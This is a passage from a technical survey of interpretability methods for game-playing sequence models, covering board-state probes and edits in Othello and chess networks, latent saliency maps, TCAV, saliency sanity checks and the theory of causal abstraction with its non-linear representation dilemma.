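Hazineh and colleagues then varied the size of the network. Even a model with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes decoded the board from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model. Editing did not steer the one-layer models' moves, but a model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one. The failure in the one-layer models is hard to interpret because only the linear classifier that scores the moves comes after their single layer, so no later layer can apply the rules to the edited board. A model this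 small might still use some form of the board inside that layer.

Brodjian and colleagues found a similar pattern in their eight-layer network. Edits worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onward. They propose that the early layers gather information from previous moves, the middle layers hold a compressed representation of the board, and the later layers compute the legal moves without using the move history again. A single linear edit in the middle layers was enough in their experiments, so the repeated edits that Li and colleagues used are not always necessary. The difference may come from the networks or the strength of the edits.

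They also tested a more drastic edit, which replaced the whole activation vector at the latest move after one layer. The replacement came from a small network, called an inverse map, that they trained to produce an activation vector from a board. The predictions still moved most of the way to the legal moves of the new board, so the later layers could do without most of the other information in the original vector.

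### Chess trained on human games

The Othello edits succeeded on the network trained on random legal moves. Attempts on the network trained on human games went poorly, according to *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). Karvonen suspected that the human data set was too small, and trained two chess networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read and predict games one character at a time, in standard chess notation.

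Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and edited the activations to remove it from the network's representation of the board. To remove a white pawn from C2, for example, he subtracted the probe's "my pawn" direction for C2. He then drew five moves from the network's predictions and checked whether they were legal on the board without that piece.

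| Network | Probe accuracy | Legal on edited board, before edit | Legal on edited board, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 40.5% | 92.0% |

Probes on networks with random weights reached about 75%, so the training accounts for a large part of the accuracy.

Deleting a piece is in one respect a weaker test than flipping an Othello disc. Deletion mostly forbids moves, so the edit could score well just by making the network avoid moves from C2, without making it represent C2 as empty. Karvonen's results contain some evidence against this. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the edited board, but only 85.4% were legal on the original one. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only with the piece gone, as a queen's move to C2 would be if the pawn still stood there in the actual game. Without the edit, only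 0.1% of the network's moves were illegal on the original board.

The edits also had side effects. After Karvonen erased the C2 pawn in one example, the probe's picture of the other pawns became less distinct. Editing worked best in the middle of the network, as in Othello. Editing only the fifth of the model's eight layers gave 85.5% legal moves, compared with 7.7% for the first and 42.5% for the last. When he searched for the best edit strength separately for each position, about 98% of moves were legal, but this is an upper estimate because the search used the correct answers.

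The moves in human games depend on the players' skill as well as the rules. A probe on the 16-layer model distinguished games by weaker players from games by stronger ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the model had random weights. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in low-skill games from the average in high-skill games and added the resulting direction to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the 16-layer network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. He suggests that a random opening makes the game look like one between weak players, so the network predicts poor moves to match. Explaining a network's predictions can therefore require a domain model that includes the players' skill as well as the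 board.

### The limits of probe edits in a larger test

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested piece removal on a much larger scale. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, with each move written as a pair of squares. They scored each edit by the total probability the network gave to legal continuations, and averaged the scores over nearly 500,000 tests, including control edits.

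The unedited network put an average of 99.7% of its probability on legal continuations of the original board and 41.0% on legal continuations of the target board, which has the chosen piece removed. Subtracting the linear probe's direction from the activations raised the second figure to 88.8%. The "88% success rate" in the paper's abstract is this average probability, not the share of edits that succeeded completely. Results for individual edits varied widely.

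As a control, Davis and colleagues added a random vector of the same length as the probe's vector. The network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vector, but only 0.05% of the time with the probe's vector. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just its length.

In a second control, they added the activation vector from six tokens later in the same game. Only 62.0% of the probability then fell on legal continuations of the later board. They conclude that this vector carries too much information for a precise edit. However, they added it to the current vector instead of replacing the current vector, so the result mixes information about two boards. The low score is therefore weak evidence about what a full replacement would do.

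Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They hoped these directions would isolate single facts about the board better than the raw activations do. The edits barely helped. They report a 41% success rate in their abstract, the same as the unedited network's score on the target board. They suggest that the autoencoders split the activations in ways that help reconstruct them but don't correspond to pieces and squares.

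Another limitation is that the result depends on the strength of the edit. If the edit is too weak, nothing changes, and if it is far too strong, the network produces nonsense. An earlier study, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025), found that the strength should fall exponentially as the game gets longer if the output is to remain valid. A fixed strength will therefore suit some positions better than others, and an edit may fail only because its strength was wrong.

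Some probes on other chess models decode board states that the networks do not appear to use. A later section covers this problem along with the behavioural tests.

### Boards that can be decoded but not edited

To test how far these results depend on the rules of the game, Brodjian and colleagues trained the same eight-layer architecture on standard Othello and three simplified versions. In two of the simplified versions, a player may place a disc on any square next to one of their own discs, and only one of these two flips discs. The third keeps the standard placement rule but never flips discs.

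They scored edits on the squares whose legality should change, with

edit index = (d_original − d_edited) / (d_original + d_edited)

where d_original is the distance between the network's prediction and the correct prediction for the original board, and d_edited is the distance to the correct prediction for the edited board. The index runs from −1, when the edit has no effect, to +1, when it works perfectly. Probe skill in the table is the share of errors that a linear probe removes compared with always guessing the most common label for a square.

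| Rules | Probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The board is easiest to decode in the game where editing fails most completely. In that game, each square gets the same colour every time, so the players fill in the same checkerboard in a different order. A probe can therefore score perfectly by detecting which squares are occupied, and the network has no need to represent colour separately. The training games also never show which moves would be legal if a disc had the other colour, so the network has not learned what to predict after an edit that changes a disc's colour.

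The result for the game with adjacent placement and no flips is more surprising, because the legal moves still depend on the colours. A linear probe on the raw list of moves did as well in this game as one on the trained network, so the high score need not reflect any computation by the network. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the inverse map for a single move number instead of all of them, it succeeded, with an index of +0.86. The network's activations can therefore be edited to represent a new board in this game, but the right edit may depend on the move number.

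Brodjian and colleagues suggest that complicated rules leave a network fewer ways to predict well without tracking the full board. If so, standard Othello is a favourable case, and a correspondence found there may not appear in simpler domains. The comparison covers four sets of rules and one architecture, so it supports the explanation but does not establish it.

An edit can also succeed when the network does not represent the state as the domain model does. The same researchers trained a network on Rayworld, a simulation of two moving discs that an observer sees through a fan of rays. Edits along the probes' directions failed to move a disc in the predicted view, but edits made with the inverse map did move it. They examined the intermediate layers and concluded that the map was writing a rough version of the next view into the network, not the discs' positions. Meeting the editing condition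 therefore shows that an experimenter can control the network through the domain state, but it does not show how the network arrives at its own predictions.

All these edits concern a single prediction. Brodjian and colleagues report that an edit can persist as the sequence continues if they also rewrite the history, as one would expect for a transformer given the updating condition.

### Does the network rely on the edited direction?

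A successful edit shows that changing the activations along some direction is enough to change the output, but not that the network relies on that direction in ordinary games. To test reliance, an experimenter can remove the decoded information and check whether the predictions get worse. Brodjian and colleagues credit this method, called amnesic probing, to Elazar and colleagues (2021).

For a single direction v of length one, the simplest removal is

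h ← h − (v · h) v

Removing a direction v from the activations sets their component along v to zero for every input, so they no longer differ along v. In an Othello network, an experimenter could remove the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" on D4, then check the network's predictions for moves whose legality depends on D4. If the predictions are still correct, the network did not need that direction. If the network makes more errors on those moves than it does when a random direction is removed, it probably did need it.

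Removing information about a property can make the property seem less or more important to the network than it is. If the removal doesn't hurt the network's performance, the network may still use the property, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the activations or a later component may take over when an earlier one stops working. The experimenter should train a new probe after the removal to check that the information is gone. A drop in performance can also mislead, because the removal may have damaged other information that shares the removed direction.

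In an Othello experiment that comes closer to a removal, Nanda and colleagues trained a probe for the discs flipped by the latest move, then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs. If the network uses this signal, it should then predict moves as though the disc had kept its old colour. The average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the signal affects the moves, though the edit was less complete than a direct change to the disc.

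### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for an edit to succeed along a direction that the network does not normally use to carry the information. In their set-up, the new value comes from the same network's activations on another input. With h_A and h_B for the activations on inputs A and B, the edit along a direction v of length one is

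h_B ← h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Suppose v is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, neither of which carries information from the input to the output. The first is disconnected, meaning that its value differs between A and B but no later part of the network responds to it. The second is dormant, meaning that its value is the same for A and B but changing it would change the output.

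For example, suppose each activation is a pair (disconnected value, dormant value), and let A be (1, 0) and B be (−1, 0). The mixed direction v is (1, 1)/√2, and the difference between A and B along it is 2/√2. The edit therefore adds (1, 1) to B, giving (0, 1). The dormant value, which is 0 for both original inputs, is now 1, and this changes the output. A and B differ only along the disconnected direction, and only the dormant direction affects the output, but to the experimenter it looks as if v holds the property that distinguishes A from B.

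Makelov and colleagues report such directions in language models in two tasks, one about which name completes a sentence and the other about recalling facts. They argue that the risk is high inside the part of each layer that processes each position separately. That part has many internal values, and the linear map that produces its output ignores many directions among them, so there are plenty of disconnected directions. They consider edits to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

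Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They argue that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but grant that the examples have advanced the field.

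The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same algebra. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the component may instead contain two directions that both encode the property and whose effects normally cancel out, but they find it implausible that so many components would be built this way. On either reading, the edit produces activations unlike those in ordinary use, and its success alone does not show how the network normally computes the answer.

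The problem is most serious when a researcher finds a direction by searching for one that changes the output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) does this deliberately, using no probe and altering the activations to make a chosen continuation more likely. The paper argues that edits defined by a probe may not match the way the model forms its predictions, and it reports more reliable control on two language benchmarks. But such an edit is a weak test of a domain model, because it is designed to produce the output that would count as evidence.

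The Othello edits are less exposed to this objection. They act on the residual stream, using probes that were trained only to read the board, without information about which moves should follow. Such a probe is unlikely to put much weight on a direction that never varies in ordinary games. It is also unlikely that dormant directions for dozens of squares would happen to produce the right legal moves on thousands of edited boards, including boards that no game can reach. Ruling that out would require tracing how the later layers get from the edited squares to the moves.

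## Saliency maps drawn over the domain's state

State edits test whether a network uses its representation of the board, and they can also help explain a single prediction. If flipping one disc in the representation makes a move much less likely, the prediction depended on that disc. Li and colleagues repeat the edit for each disc and colour its square by how much the move's probability changes. They call the picture a latent saliency map because it describes the network's internal, or latent, representation instead of its input.

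### From one edit to a map

To explain why the network predicts a move m:

1. Run the network normally on the recorded moves and note the probability p₀ of m.
2. Choose an occupied square s. Run the network again, editing the activations so that they represent the disc on s in the other colour, and note the new probability pₛ of m.
3. Give the square the score S(s) = p₀ − pₛ.
4. Do the same for every other occupied square, starting each time from the unedited activations.

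A positive score means the disc, in its current colour, makes m more likely. Before drawing the map, Li and colleagues subtract the board's mean score from each square's score. They draw maps for the network's top-ranked move, but the procedure works for any move.

The small position from the first section shows what a map should look like. White has discs on D3, D4 and D5, Black has discs on E3, E4 and E5, and Black is to move. Suppose an ideal network gives each of the K legal moves a probability of 1/K and gives illegal moves nothing. The copy trained on synthetic games comes close to this, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, point out. The match is weaker late in the game, where Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1%. For the move C4, the ideal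 network gives these scores:

| Disc flipped | Legal moves afterwards | Probability of C4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | C2, C3, C4, C5, C6 | 0.200 | |
| D3 | C3, C4, C5, C6, D6 | 0.200 | 0 |
| D4 | C2, C3, C5, C6, D2, D6 | 0 | 0.200 |
| D5 | C2, C3, C4, C5, D2 | 0.200 | 0 |
| E3 | C2, C3, C4, C5, C6, E2 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| E4 | C3, C5 | 0 | 0.200 |
| E5 | C2, C3, C4, C5, C6, E6 | 0.167 | 0.033 |

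The map highlights D4, the white disc that a move at C4 would trap, and E4, the black disc at the other end of the line.

Most saliency methods score parts of the input instead. In this game the input is a list of two moves, E3 and D3, so such a map would have only two entries. It might mark both, since E3 turned the disc on E4 black and D3 turned the disc on D4 white. It could not mark D4 or E4, because the vocabulary has no tokens for the four central squares. The latent map is expressed in terms of the board, as is the rule when people state it. But the map relies on a probe and an edit, and errors in either can end up in it.

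### What the maps of Othello-GPT look like

Li and colleagues drew maps for two copies of the network, one trained on synthetic games and one on championship games, starting the edits at layer 4. On the synthetic copy's maps, the squares that make the move legal score high, and nearly all others score lower. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess from these maps that the network's goal is to make legal moves. On the championship copy's maps, the squares that matter for legality usually score high too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since expert moves depend on features of the whole board.

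That explanation is plausible, but the extra marks could also be noise. Probes were less accurate on the championship copy than on the synthetic one, and edits reportedly worked poorly on it. An edit that disturbs several squares would spread high scores across the board whether or not the network was weighing strategy. Cao and colleagues also cite evidence, covered in a later section, that the championship copy does not treat the same board as the same state. If so, a map over the board can explain only part of the championship copy's predictions.

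Readers also have to judge by eye, from a handful of maps, whether the right squares are highlighted. Hazineh and colleagues repeated the exercise with a linear probe and edits at layer 6. They recorded changes in the move's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, and included moves that were illegal on the original board. Flipping a disc raised a move's logit if the flip would make the move legal and lowered it if the flip would make the move illegal. They call the maps "only a qualitative demonstration" and note that the maps cover only flipped discs. Neither study measured how often the highlighted squares agree with the rule across many positions, and later work does not appear to have done so.

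A player can only move to an empty square, but because the procedure only flips discs, it never fills the square it is explaining. The map therefore cannot show that the square's being empty matters. Edits that erase or add discs could show this.

### When a move is legal for two reasons

C3 is legal along two lines in the small position. It traps D3 against E3 vertically and D4 against E5 diagonally. The same six flips now give a very different map:

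| Disc flipped | Is C3 still legal? | Probability of C3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | yes, by the diagonal | 0.200 | 0 |
| D4 | yes, by the vertical | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| D5 | yes, by both | 0.200 | 0 |
| E3 | yes, by the diagonal | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| E4 | yes, by both | 0.500 | −0.300 |
| E5 | yes, by the vertical | 0.167 | 0.033 |

The network follows the rules perfectly, yet none of the four discs that make C3 legal scores more than 0.033, because breaking one of the two lines leaves the other intact.

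Li and colleagues describe this problem in an appendix. A line makes a move legal only if it has opposing discs next to the move and a disc of the player's own colour at the far end, which is an AND condition. The eight possible lines are combined by an OR condition, since one working line is enough. Flipping one disc at a time can reveal the AND condition but not the OR condition.

The appendix reports a similar effect inside one line: if a move traps several discs, the map marks only the first. When a line runs from the new disc through three white discs to a black one, turning the first white disc black leaves nothing trapped, so the move becomes illegal. Turning the second one black leaves the first trapped between it and the new disc, so the move stays legal. By this argument, the maps mark all the trapped discs only when there is one per line, although the essay in The Gradient says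 that they mark trapped discs in general. The black disc at the far end can also go unmarked if another black disc lies directly behind it, because the line would still end in a black disc if the nearer one were turned white.

Li and colleagues leave the OR problem to future research. One remedy is to flip several discs at once. In the example, flipping D3 and D4 together breaks both lines, and the probability of C3 falls from 0.200 to 0. An experimenter can also find out which discs matter within one line by first breaking the other. With D4 already flipped, C3 has a probability of 0.167, and flipping either D3 or E3 as well brings it to 0.

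Flipping discs in sets takes many trials if the experimenter does not know which sets to try. A board with 30 discs has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a move that is legal along three lines needs at least three flips unless the lines share a disc. Each extra flip also adds its own side effects. Using the rule to choose the sets takes far fewer trials, but then the map can only confirm a rule that the experimenter already has.

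In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss the same problem for experiments that copy activations from one input to another. Disrupting one branch of an OR has no effect, so they recommend starting from a disrupted run and restoring one part at a time. Here, both lines would start broken. Restoring D3 to white makes C3 legal again through the vertical, and restoring D4 instead makes it legal through the diagonal. For an AND, disrupting parts works better than restoring them, so testing Othello's rule requires both methods. Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the neurons behind one legalising pattern only on positions where a chosen alternative pattern is absent.

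### When the number of legal moves changes

In the map of C3, the score with the largest magnitude is −0.300, for E4, which is on neither of C3's lines. Flipping E4 makes C2, C4 and C6 illegal and leaves only two legal moves, so the ideal network raises the probability of C3 from 1/5 to 1/2. The score therefore reflects the loss of the other three moves.

A flip that changes the number of legal moves from K to K′ gives the disc a score of 1/K − 1/K′ for every move that stays legal. If the number falls from 10 to 9, the probability of each remaining move rises from 0.100 to 0.111, so the disc scores −0.011 for moves whose legality the flip doesn't change. In the same position, a disc whose flip makes a move illegal scores 0.100 for that move. The distortion is small enough to overlook here, but it grows when there are few legal moves.

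Subtracting the board's mean score does not fix this, because it shifts every square by the same amount while the distortion varies from flip to flip. For C3, the mean score over the six discs is −0.033. Subtracting it leaves E4 still standing out at −0.267 and raises D5, which is irrelevant to C3, from 0 to 0.033.

A better remedy is to compare the move with other moves. A network's probabilities come from its logits z through

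log p(m) = z(m) − log Σ exp(z)

where the sum runs over all moves. The last term is the same for every move, so it cancels in the difference between two log probabilities. When E4 flips, C3 and C5 both go from 0.200 to 0.500 and their difference stays at zero. When D4 flips, C4 drops far below C5, as it should. The comparison move must be legal both before and after the edit, or its own change will distort the result.

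When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this logit difference most. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure also affects maps of language models. In experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that measuring probability gave the last token of the subject's name more weight than measuring logit difference did.

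Singh and colleagues use a cruder measure, which counts how often a move's probability falls below 10%, 5% or 1% of its original value. Sharing probability among more legal moves could cause such a drop only if the number of legal moves rose more than tenfold.

For programs that receive the board as input, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, built a correction into the score itself. They remove a piece and measure Δp, the fall in the chosen move's share relative to the other moves. They also measure D, how much the balance among the other moves shifts, and convert it into r = 1/(1 + D). The saliency is

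2rΔp / (r + Δp)

which is low if either number is low. A piece that mostly affects other moves therefore gets little credit. However, the method considers only moves that are legal both before and after the change, so it cannot explain why a move is legal. It would suit the championship copy better, where the question is why the network prefers one legal move to another.

### Concept activation vectors

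Latent saliency maps extend a method for image classifiers that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's classification of zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector v. With f(x) for the activations on picture x and h for the zebra logit, the sensitivity to stripes is

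S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move towards "striped". The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Any two sets of pictures yield some vector, even if the concept is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

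In Othello, the probe's direction for "D4 is mine" plays the role of v. For a small step α along it,

p(h + αv) − p(h) ≈ α ∇p(h) · v

where h now stands for the activations and p for the probability of the move. The left side is the effect of an actual edit, and the right side is its linear approximation. Li and colleagues describe their maps as a generalisation of TCAV for this reason.

The approximation can fail badly for a rule that switches a move on or off. Let x be −1 when D4 is "yours" and +1 when it is "mine", and suppose the probability of C4 is 0.2 whenever x is negative and 0 otherwise. The derivative at x = −1 is zero, but a full flip gives a score of 0.2. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) had already replaced the derivative with an actual shift of the activations for image classifiers, because the derivative misses this kind of non-linearity in the later layers.

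A latent map also records the size of each effect, whereas the TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative. *α-TCAV* (2026) accordingly describes the score as the prevalence of positive derivatives. The maps have no counterpart to Kim and colleagues' significance test, but an experimenter could add one by retraining the probes on different games and checking that the same squares stand out.

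Both methods depend on the direction being right. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that vectors from a widely used type of classifier can give arbitrary TCAV scores. In a test with artificial birds, where the true sensitivities were known, noise made the measured influence of wings negative for one network. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a concept's vector can be inconsistent across layers or entangled with other concepts.

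*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024), a student report, gives an example of entanglement in an Othello network. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so an edit meant to flip only A1 also flipped B2 in the representation. The network then wrongly gave B4 a low probability, although flipping A1 alone should not have changed the legal moves. A saliency map for B4 would have marked A1 as important. Decoding the whole board after each edit, and discarding edits that changed other squares, would catch such errors.

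### How to check a map

A convincing saliency map is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. In a variant, they randomised each layer on its own. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradients passed this test, but a popular method called guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps throughout. Some of its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

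Visual inspection missed some of the changes. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, although the rank correlation between the signed maps had dropped to about zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of a properly trained network. The comparison between the synthetic and championship copies of Othello-GPT is loosely similar, since the two share an architecture and differ only in their training data.

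Randomising weights from the output down is especially useful for testing a latent saliency map, because randomising only the layers above the edit leaves the board decodable but destroys the computation that turns it into moves. If the map for C4 still highlighted D4 and E4, the pattern would have to come from the edit itself. Once the randomisation reaches the edited layer, the experimenter has to train new probes, because the old directions no longer represent anything.

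This test is only a minimal requirement. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its outcome depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes it on tasks built so that the relevant object is known. In Othello, the relevant discs are known for every position, because a rule engine can list the discs that make a move legal.

Puri and colleagues tested their new saliency method on chess in a similar way. Three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and the researchers compared each method's scores with the majority's choice. In a separate study, club-level players solved 56.67% of puzzles without a map, 72.41% with the new method's maps, and 40.84% and 24.60% with those of two older methods. Bad maps can therefore make players perform worse than they would with no map.

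One way to score an Othello map is to compute how often it ranks a disc that makes the move legal above one that does not, counting ties as half. The ideal network's map for C4 scores 1. Its map for C3 scores 0.94, even though the positive values in that map come entirely from changes in the number of legal moves. A ranking measure alone would not reveal either failure, so the check should also include the size of the map's values. It also needs a baseline that ignores the network, such as marking the discs nearest to the move, because the discs that make a move legal are often close to it.

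## What theory says a correspondence must satisfy

Probes, state edits and saliency maps each test part of a match between a network and a model of its domain. A theory called causal abstraction defines the whole match. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. The theory applies to any algorithm, not only the rules of a game. But if nothing limits how we translate between activations and variables, almost any network matches almost any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

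### Algorithms as causal models

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, introduce the theory with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one. If we write each object as a 0 or a 1, an obvious algorithm has three rules:

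- B₁ = 1 if a₁ = a₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if a₃ = a₄, otherwise 0
- C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 ("no")

A causal model has variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. To run the model, we fill in the inputs and apply the rules in order. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule with a fixed value and leave the other rules alone. If we fix B₂ at 1, for instance, a₃ and a₄ no longer affect the answer.

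A rule engine for Othello is a causal model. Its inputs are the moves, its intermediate variables are the 64 squares and the side to move, and its output is the list of legal moves. Turning D4 black while leaving the recorded moves unchanged is an intervention on this model. A neural network is a causal model too, with activations as variables and weights that determine how they affect one another. The theory compares the two models under interventions as well as in ordinary runs.

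### Swapping one variable between two runs

The following small network, simplified from an example by Geiger and colleagues, solves the same puzzle. ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero.

h₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), h₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₁), h₃ = ReLU(a₃ − a₄), h₄ = ReLU(a₄ − a₃)

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" otherwise. We hypothesize that h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, since both are zero exactly when the first pair matches, and that h₃ and h₄ together correspond to B₂.

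An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base and a source. We run both, copy one variable's value from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. We do the same in the algorithm and compare the answers. Here the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source is (0, 1, 1, 1), and we copy B₁:

| Run | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
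| Base | 1, 0 | no | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | no |
| Source | 0, 1 | no | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with the source's B₁ | 0, 0 | yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

Both ordinary runs give "no", so the "yes" after the swap cannot be a copy of either answer. The wrong hypothesis that h₁ alone plays the role of B₁ would have failed this test, because the swap would have replaced a 0 with a 0 and the answer would have stayed "no".

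The formal definition requires agreement for all such interventions. We divide the network's activations into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, with any unused activations left over. For each group we also need a rule that translates its values into the variable's values. The algorithm is then a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(run(network, i)) = run(algorithm, ω(i))

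for every intervention i on whole groups. Here ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The division into groups matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself reveal where the network represents each variable.

In the terms of the first section, τ is a decoder and the swap is an editor. The new values in the Othello-GPT edits came from a probe, whereas those in an interchange intervention come from another run of the network. To change D4, we would copy the part of the activations matched to D4 from a game in which the disc there belongs to the other player. Each part then has a value that the network produced, although the combination may be new, like a board that no game can reach.

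### Learning which directions to swap

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Suppose two neurons hold n₁ = B₁ + B₂ and n₂ = B₁ − B₂. Swapping either neuron's value changes both variables. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them, because (n₁ + n₂)/√2 depends only on B₁ and (n₂ − n₁)/√2 depends only on B₂.

An alignment map φ generalises this step. It is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which we assign to the algorithm's variables. An interchange intervention through φ works as follows:

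1. Run the network on the base and the source up to the chosen layer.
2. Apply φ to both sets of activations.
3. Copy the numbers assigned to the chosen variable from the source into the base.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result and let the remaining layers finish.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and four co-authors proposed in earlier work, finds φ by training. In the original version, φ is a rotation. The experimenter chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many numbers to assign to each variable. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the correct output after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts φ to make the network more likely to give that output, while the network's weights stay fixed.

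The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on held-out pairs after which the network's top output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that on the puzzle with two pairs, the earlier work found no groups of neurons in a trained network that fit the algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm.

The map, unlike the probes for Othello-GPT, is trained to produce the same outputs that count as success, so a high score may be due more to the map than to the network.

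### A map that does the computation itself

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. A circuit solves the two-pair puzzle with different variables:

- D₁ = 1 if a₁ = a₂, otherwise 0
- D₂ = the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step
- C = D₂

D₁ is a dead end, since nothing later depends on it, and no variable records whether the second pair matches. Now take the alignment map

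B₁ = D₁, and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0

We can invert the map, because D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ = B₂. With the same base as before, the circuit has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which the map turns into B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. Copying B₁ = 0 from the source gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0. The inverse map turns these into D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, and the circuit's answer becomes "yes", which matches the algorithm's.

All the other swaps succeed too, so the circuit gets a perfect score for an algorithm it does not appear to use. The inverse map compares B₁ and B₂, and the circuit only copies the result to its output.

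A linear map could not do this, because the change that a swap makes to the activations would depend only on the difference between the two runs. When a swap takes D₁ from 1 to 0 and D₂ is the same in the base and the source, that difference is the same whether D₂ is 1 or 0. But the swap has to lower D₂ if it was 1 and raise it if it was 0.

### Any algorithm, almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently complicated map can do the same for nearly any network. Their theorem allows φ to be any invertible function on each layer, and it covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs. Any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

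- The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts, digital images and lists of moves.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes that output the clear favourite.
- The network is large enough to assign one neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
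- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, because some networks with large vocabularies can never rank certain words first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time. Because there are only countably many inputs, a layer can produce only countably many activation vectors. There are far more real numbers than that, so Sutter and colleagues can give each vector a code made of numbers, each of which identifies the whole vector. Different inputs give different vectors, so each number also identifies the input. Anyone with the full table of codes could therefore look up the value of any variable of the algorithm from any one of these numbers.

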